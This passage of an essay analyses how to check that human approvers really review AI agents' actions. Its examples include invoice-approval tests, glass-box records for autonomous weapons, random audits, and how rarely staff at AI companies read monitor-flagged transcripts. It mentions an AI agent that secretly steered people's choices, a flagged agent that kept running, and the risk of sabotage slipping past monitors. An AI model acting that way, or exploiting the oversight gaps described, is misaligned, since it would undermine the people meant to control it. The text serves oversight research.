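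People are more forthcoming when asked directly what they relied on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult evidence before accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. When they said they hadn't used the evidence, they reported relying on the AI's explanation 59% of the time and on their own knowledge 27% of the time. They agreed with the AI in 64% of those cases, compared with 50% when they had used the evidence. Checkboxes for "contract", "supplier file", "phone call" and "the agent's summary" may therefore get more honest answers than an empty text field.

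### Reasons that someone can test

Lumbroso suggests a way to make reasons more useful. Each reason should include the condition under which the decision would have gone the other way. For the transfer, the manager might write:

> "I called Vendor X on the number we already had, and its finance office confirmed the new account. Without that confirmation I would have refused."

This is easy to invent, as Lumbroso acknowledges, but unlike "looks fine", it contains a prediction that someone can check. Lumbroso proposes having a second reader predict from the record how a change in the circumstances would affect the decision, then making that change to test the prediction. The proposal is mainly for AI agents, because the same model can decide the altered case with no memory of the original, while a manager would remember it.

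A company can still try something similar with people. A few weeks later, it could plant a request from another supplier with a new bank account and no phone confirmation. If the manager approves it, the stated condition probably had little influence on the earlier decision. One such approval proves little, since the manager may have had a bad day, but several would be hard to explain away. Lumbroso warns that without any checks of this kind, a form with many fields is still only a rubber stamp.

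### Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation

If approvers can't reliably report how the agent influenced them, the company can record what they think before the agent can influence them. The manager first sees the invoice, the contract and the supplier's file, and enters "pay", "refuse" or "unsure". The software timestamps this answer and only then shows the agent's recommendation. The manager then makes the final decision and signs both it and the first answer.

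With the manager's first judgment on record, a verifier can count how often the manager switches to the agent's view. Suppose that over a year the manager first disagrees with the agent on 40 payments, then switches on 38 of them. The agent may be right that often. If it isn't, the record shows that the manager is deferring to the agent, which well-written reasons for the 40 decisions might have hidden.

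Ghanem calls this "judgement before verdict" and argues that someone who reads the machine's answer first is no longer an independent check on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about people who review AI-generated research. If reviewers adopt the agent's framing, the review measures how closely they agree with the agent, not whether its claim is true.

The experimental results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarizes research on "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that interrupt automatic acceptance, such as asking for a reason or answer. It reports that these steps reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more consistently than explanations did. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. However, when 373 people judged the risk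 that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people a company would most want to help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also found few statistically significant differences between the steps it compared in how often people overlooked errors.

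Hiding the recommendation is harder for an agent's payments than for a medical diagnosis, because the manager knows from the submitted transfer that the agent recommends paying. It is more practical to hide the details. The manager could work out from the contract how much is due this month before the screen shows $500,000. A manager who hasn't opened the contract will usually get this wrong, so the answer is a safeguard and also evidence of whether the manager checked. Lumbroso notes that people like and trust systems less when they have to decide first, so a company should expect complaints and reserve the step for payments that justify them.

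### Questions about the request

Working out the amount due is already a kind of comprehension question. A fuller test might ask ten questions about the transfer, with four possible answers each and a pass mark of eight. Someone who guesses every answer passes with probability

P(at least 8 of 10) = 45 × 0.25⁸ × 0.75² + 10 × 0.25⁹ × 0.75 + 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.04%

That is about one in 2,400. The result depends heavily on how good the wrong answers are:

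| Approver | Chance of getting each question right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four answers | 25% | 0.04% |
| Can rule out two answers by common sense | 50% | 5.5% |
| Understands the payment well | 90% | 93% |
| Passes the questions to a capable AI | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

If two of the four answers to each question are obviously wrong, an approver who has read nothing is about 130 times more likely to pass by guessing. The company should test the questions on colleagues who haven't seen the documents, and replace any that they answer correctly too often.

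The questions also have to test whether the manager understands the payment. "What is the amount?" tests only whether someone can copy a number from the screen, but answering "What can we recover if Vendor X doesn't deliver?" requires knowing what the payment commits the company to. The answer key should come from the contract, not the agent's summary. If the summary is wrong, a manager would have to repeat its mistake to pass.

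Some evidence suggests that questions can distinguish between people whose approvals look alike. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well programmers understood code after working on it with an AI agent. Those who had automatically accepted the agent's changes understood the code less well than those who had reviewed each file. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people, and more capable programmers may also be more inclined to review.

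### When an AI supplies the answers

The last row of the table describes the serious problem. The manager can paste the questions into a chatbot, or ask the invoice agent, which has the contract, and get ten correct answers in a few seconds. The record would then be the same as for a manager who had studied the contract all morning, so the identical-bits argument applies to the answers too.

Without AI help, someone who understands a payment well is about 2,200 times as likely to pass the test as someone who doesn't and has to guess (93% ÷ 0.04%). If one in five approvers who don't understand the payment used an AI to pass, and the rest guessed, that ratio would fall to less than 5 (93% ÷ 20%). The company can't fix this by writing harder questions, because its managers are likely to start failing them before the AI does.

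Time limits don't help much either, since an AI reads faster than a person. Supervision does help. The manager answers in a room with a supervisor, without a phone, on a computer that can open only the test and the documents. A video call is weaker because the camera may not show a second screen. The supervisor should confirm who took the test and sign the result, so that it doesn't depend on the manager's word alone.

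At half a minute per question, the test takes five minutes, or two hours a day for 24 payments. Few companies would accept for long a test that doubles the time the manager spends on reviews and also takes two hours of the supervisor's day.

Testing a random sample takes far less time. The software reveals whether it has selected a payment for a test only after the manager approves it. If it selects one payment a day, the test takes each person five minutes a day. The manager can't predict which payment will be selected, so the only reliable way to prepare is to understand them all. A manager who fails to understand one payment in five would have an 89% chance of being tested on at least one of those payments in ten tests (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

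With sampling, however, the auditor learns how often the manager understands payments in general, but has direct evidence only about the payments in the sample. The company should therefore always test the few payments that matter most, such as the transfer to Vendor X.

### A conversation with an examiner

For a payment of that size, a conversation may be better than a test. An examiner who knows the contract can ask the manager to explain the transfer and follow up on anything vague. For example, if the manager says the vendor needs the money before delivery, the examiner can ask what happens if the delivery never comes. A manager who has only memorized a summary will usually run out of answers after two or three questions like this. The examiner can also recognize a good answer that wouldn't have been among the options on a multiple-choice test.

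The conversation should take place before the company releases the money. It can show only what the manager understands at that moment, and a quick thinker may work out the contract while talking about it. Before the money moves, that hardly matters, because the company still gets a decision from someone who understands the contract. Three weeks later, the same answers would be weak evidence that the manager understood the contract when approving it.

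Ten minutes of two people's time is reasonable for checking a $500,000 transfer. It is harder to find an examiner who understands the business, has read the same documents and doesn't report to the manager. Examiners' judgments are also less consistent than test scores, and a manager who speaks hesitantly or is working in a second language may seem to understand less than they do. It would help to record the conversation, with the manager's consent, so that a second examiner can listen to it.

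Examiners can become rubber stamps too. After 50 managers have explained their payments well, an examiner may sign for the 51st without asking any questions. The company can test for this by occasionally sending the examiner a colleague who has been told only the amount and the vendor's name. If the examiner passes that colleague, the examiner's other signatures are weak evidence that managers could explain their payments.

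### Understanding without deliberation

A manager could pass any of these tests without weighing whether to pay. For example, they may know that half the money goes out before delivery but not consider whether that is a reason to refuse.

Habit is one obstacle, because comprehension questions wouldn't help someone who already knows they should evaluate the work. A regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted to accepting work without evaluating it. The interviewee said "I do not think it is an awareness problem" and called it a problem of discipline.

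People can also defer to an AI when they know it is influencing them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked stocks with the help of an AI that sometimes tailored its argument to their personal circumstances. Participants acknowledged that the tailoring influenced them, but their rankings changed anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one reason people follow incorrect advice from automated systems is that they think the system's judgment is better than their own. That belief may be correct for many routine payments.

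Pressure is a different problem, because the approver may have a firm opinion and not act on it. If the finance director has made clear that Vendor X must be paid by Friday, a manager can describe the risks well and still approve the transfer. Reasons are more likely to reflect real thought if the manager writes them before deciding and doesn't know what the reader wants to hear. Lumbroso takes this distinction from research on accountability. The finance director is therefore the wrong person to collect the reasons. Asking for the strongest reason to refuse may also help, since approvers otherwise have little cause to look for one.

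Deliberation also requires that a refusal would change something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may record only that someone clicked before an action they could not alter. It recommends following a proposed action through the system to confirm that the person can stop it. A company can do this by refusing a harmless test payment and checking that the money doesn't move. It should then look at what happened after real refusals. If the finance director overruled nine of the last ten, managers will have noticed that refusing rarely changes the outcome.

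A record of a single approval cannot show whether the approver was afraid to refuse, but an anonymous survey might reveal that fear if approvers were asked how many of last month's payments they would have refused had the choice been entirely theirs.

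## Convincing a regulator or a rival

The checks so far rely on the company wanting to know whether its managers review payments. If a regulator demands proof of human review, or an insurer offers a discount for it, the company gains from passing the check whether or not anyone reads the requests. It also still controls most of what the check depends on.

The company can have its most careful manager handle every payment in the month of the audit, and cut that manager's workload from 400 requests a day to 24. It can add the contract and the supplier's file to the approval screen until the auditors leave. It can also make the reviews look careful by telling managers to keep each request open for five minutes, write a different reason every time and refuse one payment in 30. The company doesn't have to forge anything, and every signature will verify.

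In the terms of Bayes' rule, the auditor needs a record that is much more likely if the review was real than if the company staged it:

odds that the review was real, given the record = odds beforehand × P(record | real) / P(record | staged)

A company that knows what the auditor will look for can bring the last ratio close to 1 by staging reviews. The auditor's best defense is to make staging expensive. If nobody at the company knows which day or payments the auditor will pick, managers have to stage a review of every payment, every day. The company is then already paying for five minutes of a manager's time per request, so it saves little by not having managers read the requests.

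A rival is harder to convince than a regulator because it may want to find fault, and because the party under suspicion has secrets it can't show a rival. A proposal for controlling autonomous weapons is meant to address both problems.

### The glass-box scheme

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a verification scheme for a treaty that bans weapons that select and attack targets on their own but allows remotely controlled ones. It was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. One drone can operate in both ways, and changing from one to the other may take only a software switch. Armies would be very unlikely to let inspectors read the software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that even if they did, they could load a different version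 as soon as the inspectors left. The scheme therefore checks afterwards whether a person commanded each attack.

For every attack, the control station records:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a video of the console with the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the operator gave
- codes for the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work

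The state keeps this recording in what Altmann calls a "black box". A separate "glass box", with hardware and software that anyone may study, stores only a hash of the recording and the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier":

*u* = (*H*(console recording), time of command)

The weapon has boxes of its own. When it fires a gun or launches a missile, its glass box stores a second pair:

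*w* = (*H*(weapon recording), time of firing)

Immediately after the attack, the console sends *u* to the weapon, whose glass box also stores it. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack can't keep anything, so it sends its data to the control station beforehand, and the station computes both hashes.

Inspectors from an international treaty organization visit from time to time to check that the glass boxes work and that the state has installed them properly, and to download the pairs. They learn nothing about tactics from a list of hashes, and a spy who stole the list would have only what Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish".

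A later challenge would go roughly like this:

1. The organization picks an attack, either at random or because something about it looked suspicious.
2. It waits until the information no longer matters to the fighting. Altmann expects this to take months, but probably not much more than a year.
3. It asks the state for the recordings, hashes them and compares the results with the hashes it downloaded.
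4. It checks that the weapon's glass box contains the console's identifier and that the command came before the firing.
5. It studies the recordings to see whether a person selected the target and gave the order.

The state can limit what it reveals to the details the inquiry needs. If it says it has lost a recording, the organization still has the hash, so it knows the recording existed. The treaty needs a rule for this case, because otherwise a state could hide its most damaging recordings by claiming to have lost them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

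A company could copy most of this. Every day it would send an outside body the hashes of its approval records. It would keep the records and hand over any that the outside body later asked for.

### What a matching record proves

If the hashes match, the state hasn't altered the recording since the glass box stored its hash. This is strong evidence and would be easy to collect. Altmann says armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks, and that the extra software is widely used.

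But the recording may have been false from the start. The state owns the cameras and the console, so its software could issue the command while the console records an old video of an operator at work. The glass box would hash that video like any other. Inspectors would also have to examine the cameras and wiring, which they could do only during visits. Altmann acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

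Like review time, the order of the two times can only rule something out. It can show that a command came too late to have caused the firing, but an earlier command may not have caused it either, because the weapon may already have chosen the target and been about to fire anyway. The two clocks also have to agree closely. If a weapon fires half a second after the command and its clock is one second slow, an attack that did follow the command will fail the check.

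Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. An officer can lend a physical key, just as a manager can lend a security key.

The scheme's largest gap is that it can't show what the operator was thinking. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes for diplomats in Geneva, starts from the premise that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target is not human control if the person does so "without cognitive clarity or awareness". An operator who fires at whatever the computer outlines on the screen fails this test, yet the recording would show the right data, hands on the controls and a command before the shot.

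Roff and Moyes say that people have more control when they understand the result they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. People should also act while their information is current, and someone or something should be able to intervene in time. A recording can show what information the operator had and how old it was, but not whether the operator understood it.

An inspector can sometimes tell from the record that the operator could not have understood what they were approving. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. If the screen showed only three gray shapes and the word "hostile", an inspector could conclude that the operator did not meet this standard, however long they looked. They also suggest requiring one deliberate action to select a target when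 there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. If an operator regularly did both within a second, an inspector would have reason to doubt that they were deciding anything in between.

The number of targets per command also matters. Roff and Moyes argue that a person has to make a legal judgment about each attack, so a general's order to begin a campaign isn't enough. They warn that autonomous weapons may lead states to stretch the word "attack" until it covers scattered targets over a long period. Under the glass-box scheme, one command that sends a swarm against 200 vehicles would produce one valid identifier. Such a command would be the military version of a standing mandate, and a treaty would have to define how much a single command may cover.

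### Challenging records at random

Suppose that a regulator uses this method on the company with the invoice agent and asks for 60 approval records, chosen at random from the past year. If a share *f* of all the records is visibly defective, the chance of finding at least one defect is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^60

A visible defect might be an expired approval, a missing contract or a screen text that differs from the signed text. If 5% of the records have one, a regulator who checks 60 records at random will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% do, the probability falls to 45%. These probabilities are nearly the same whether the company made 6,000 approvals that year or six million, so random checks can take little work even for a very large organization.

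The regulator must have the hashes before choosing the records, since the company could otherwise alter the chosen ones before handing over their hashes. The company must also have no influence over the choice. The method covers only logged decisions, so it can't catch a company that leaves its worst ones off the log.

The calculation assumes that an inspector who looks at a defective record will recognize it as defective. If that happens only with probability *d*, the formula becomes

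P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^60

| Share of records with the fault | Chance that an inspector recognizes it | Chance that 60 checks reveal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 78% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes approvals that nobody read. The manager tapped a genuine key, the screen showed the right text, and the page stayed open for four minutes while the manager answered email. The record contains no errors, so the regulator could check all of the year's records instead of 60 and still not find one unread approval. If the 60 records showed no defects, the regulator could say that visible defects probably affect fewer than 5% of the approvals, but this would not be evidence that people review the payments.

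The regulator can do somewhat better by sampling whole days instead of single records. Sixty approvals scattered over a year will rarely include two from the same manager in the same hour. If the regulator asks for everything one manager approved on each of five random days, it can check whether reviews overlapped, whether the reasons repeat the same phrases and whether the manager had enough time to read everything. Because five days is a small sample, this method is better for learning how a manager works than for estimating how many records are defective.

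To find out whether managers notice bad requests, the regulator has to plant some. The regulator should write them, or have someone independent do it, because a company testing itself to convince an outsider can choose easy faults.

### Human review inside AI companies

AI companies have started to face this problem because they use their own agents for much of their research and programming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of work, review and decisions from staff to agents. It concludes that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but that AI monitors now do nearly all the reviewing.

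They work out how little agent activity people look at from the companies' own figures. OpenAI's numbers imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to further review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 of them:

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

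50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%

So a person reads one transcript in a million at most. These are estimates, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

A tiny share can suffice, since 60 random records were enough to detect a common defect in six million. But Anthropic's 50 transcripts are not a random sample. Automatic filters and AI summaries narrowed them down from the flagged transcripts, so they provide little evidence about what the monitors failed to flag. Random reading wouldn't help much with rare dangers either. If one transcript in a million contained sabotage, someone reading 50 random transcripts a week would take almost 400 years on average to find the first.

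The companies also have a strong reason to speed up human approval. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for human input. They also quote a warning in another company document that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". These admissions are fairly good evidence, because a company has little to gain by inventing them.

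Pistillo and colleagues suggest several measures that a government could require companies to report. One is the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that gets past both the monitors and the staff:

miss rate = flaws that neither monitors nor people identified ÷ flaws planted

Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. The monitors flag 900, and people find ten of the other 100 during their work, so the miss rate is 9%. But as worded, the measure counts a flag as a catch even if no person opens it, and at Anthropic only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. The filters presumably pass on the most serious ones. Still, it would be sensible to make companies report separately how many of the 900 a person saw and recognized.

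Another measure is the time to review and patch, which runs from the agent's action to the flag, then to a person's review, and finally to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, and the agent may have been able to continue in the meantime. A government could also take a sudden rise in this time as a warning that the reviewers can't keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

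This measure could do harm if a regulator rewarded low numbers. The easiest way to shorten a review is to read less, and very short reviews were the main sign of trouble among the judges in Utah. A regulator should want people to start quickly and to be able to pause an agent while they think, but not to finish quickly. On that view, the three minutes in OpenAI's incident are a good sign. The two and a half hours are harder to interpret, because they could reflect a careful investigation or a slow response.

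Pistillo and colleagues propose the measure closest to a test for rubber-stamping. For decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, they would plant flawed proposals from agents among the real ones and count how many the responsible people override, which applies the catch rate to senior managers. As a reason for concern, they cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favor. They don't say how often people would have chosen that option without the agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the 86% was due to the agent.

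There is no known published test of this kind on the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's auto mode and a similar automated check at OpenAI. But Anthropic said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic did run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but it measured how people respond to permission prompts, not how trained staff read flagged transcripts.

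US rules for clinical laboratories offer a model. Laboratories must analyze samples from an outside source alongside samples from patients, without being told the known results, or face sanctions. Planted proposals at an AI company should also come from outside the company.

### Who could test the reviewers

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks.

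OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with a pilot for four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Terms for three of the arrangements show how much they differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
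| What the company can have removed from reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluators can say about removals | Whether they think a removal is justified | How removals affect their conclusions | Whether removals meaningfully affected their conclusions |

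Both companies chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's six weeks of access are not comparable to employee-level access.

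The evaluators at OpenAI have not described any plans to test human approvers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four months of work on whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look at one large training run and the company's monitors, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings. These are reasonable priorities for a pilot, but even a perfect monitor doesn't help if the person who receives its warnings dismisses them without reading them.

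METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems the most promising place to start, because METR may publish assessments of the company's practices as well as its models. It could put five planted transcripts a week among the 50 or so that people read there, for a total of 60 in 12 weeks. If the reviewers caught all 60, METR could be 95% confident that their miss rate was below 5%. METR should place these transcripts directly in the reviewers' queue, since a flaw planted further upstream would probably never reach a person. It should also run the end-to-end test separately, because even excellent reviewers can't catch flaws in transcripts that the filters remove.

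Someone at the company would have to know about the test to keep the planted flaws harmless, and that person could warn the reviewers. Telling only one or two people outside the review team and letting METR choose the weeks would help. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how much people catch on an ordinary day, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

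The result would be easy to publish. "The reviewers missed nine of 60" contains no trade secret, so a company would have trouble justifying its removal. Evidence about pressure and habit is harder to publish. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. An engineer's statement that nobody on the team dares to refuse a proposal may be the most useful evidence of rubber-stamping in the assessment, but Apollo may have no way to establish it without OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

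Money is another concern. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Apollo Research also has an interest, because it proposes the tests for human reviewers and is one of the organizations that might carry them out. I don't think this makes the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to let someone else write the standard. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

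Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and there is some reason for doubt. Pistillo and colleagues write that METR's assessment at Anthropic was the most extensive independent one so far, but that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was also dropped midway. A regulator with legal powers could insist on such a check, but an invited evaluator can only report that it didn't happen.

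### What states have promised

Governments have made much broader promises of human control than any METR or Transluce will examine. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026.

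Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

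The promises need different evidence:

| Promise | Evidence that could support it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Demonstrations of the launch procedure, and exercises with observers | Whether the real system works in the same way |
| Humans are involved in military decisions made with AI | Glass-box records of attacks, with random challenges | Whether the operators understood what they approved |
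| AI is always under human control | None until the states say which systems and what kind of control | Almost everything |

Requiring a human to be "involved" is a weak requirement. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", cited by the Arms Control Association, requires a person to select and authorize specific targets. An operator might satisfy it by approving every target the computer suggests without thinking about any of them. The Association also finds no agreed definitions for AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. Russia has objected to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. Whatever Russia's motives, inspectors would have the same difficulty because they can't check a record against an unwritten standard.

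Random challenges can't support the nuclear promise. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no recent decisions to choose 60 from. An exercise is a poor substitute because the state designs the scenario and the participants know they are being watched. A president who deliberates for ten minutes in front of foreign observers might have much less time in a real crisis. To know whether the exercise resembled the actual command system, observers would also have to see that system, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power allowing that.

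Drone attacks are a better place to begin because they are numerous and armed forces already record them. Altmann suggests that states could use the glass-box method before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms that recordings are authentic. The United States and China could each deposit hashes with a third country, which would choose some attacks at random a year later and examine the recordings. If every recording showed a person giving a command before the weapon fired, this would support the weakest reading of Bessent's version of the agreement. Neither country can show even that today, though I doubt that either would let a third country watch its operators at work.

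Some evidence would have to come from people. Baker and colleagues propose six ways for states to verify rules on large-scale AI computing, and three of them rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These three need little new technology, while much of the hardware for the others doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. But nobody knows how well they work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

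Rubber-stamping may be harder to keep secret than a hidden software switch, because every operator on every shift takes part in it. But operators may not think of it as a secret, or even as a fault. The judges in Utah were surprised to learn how fast they had approved warrants. An interviewer would probably learn more by asking drone operators how many targets they refused last month and what happened afterward than by asking whether they pay attention.
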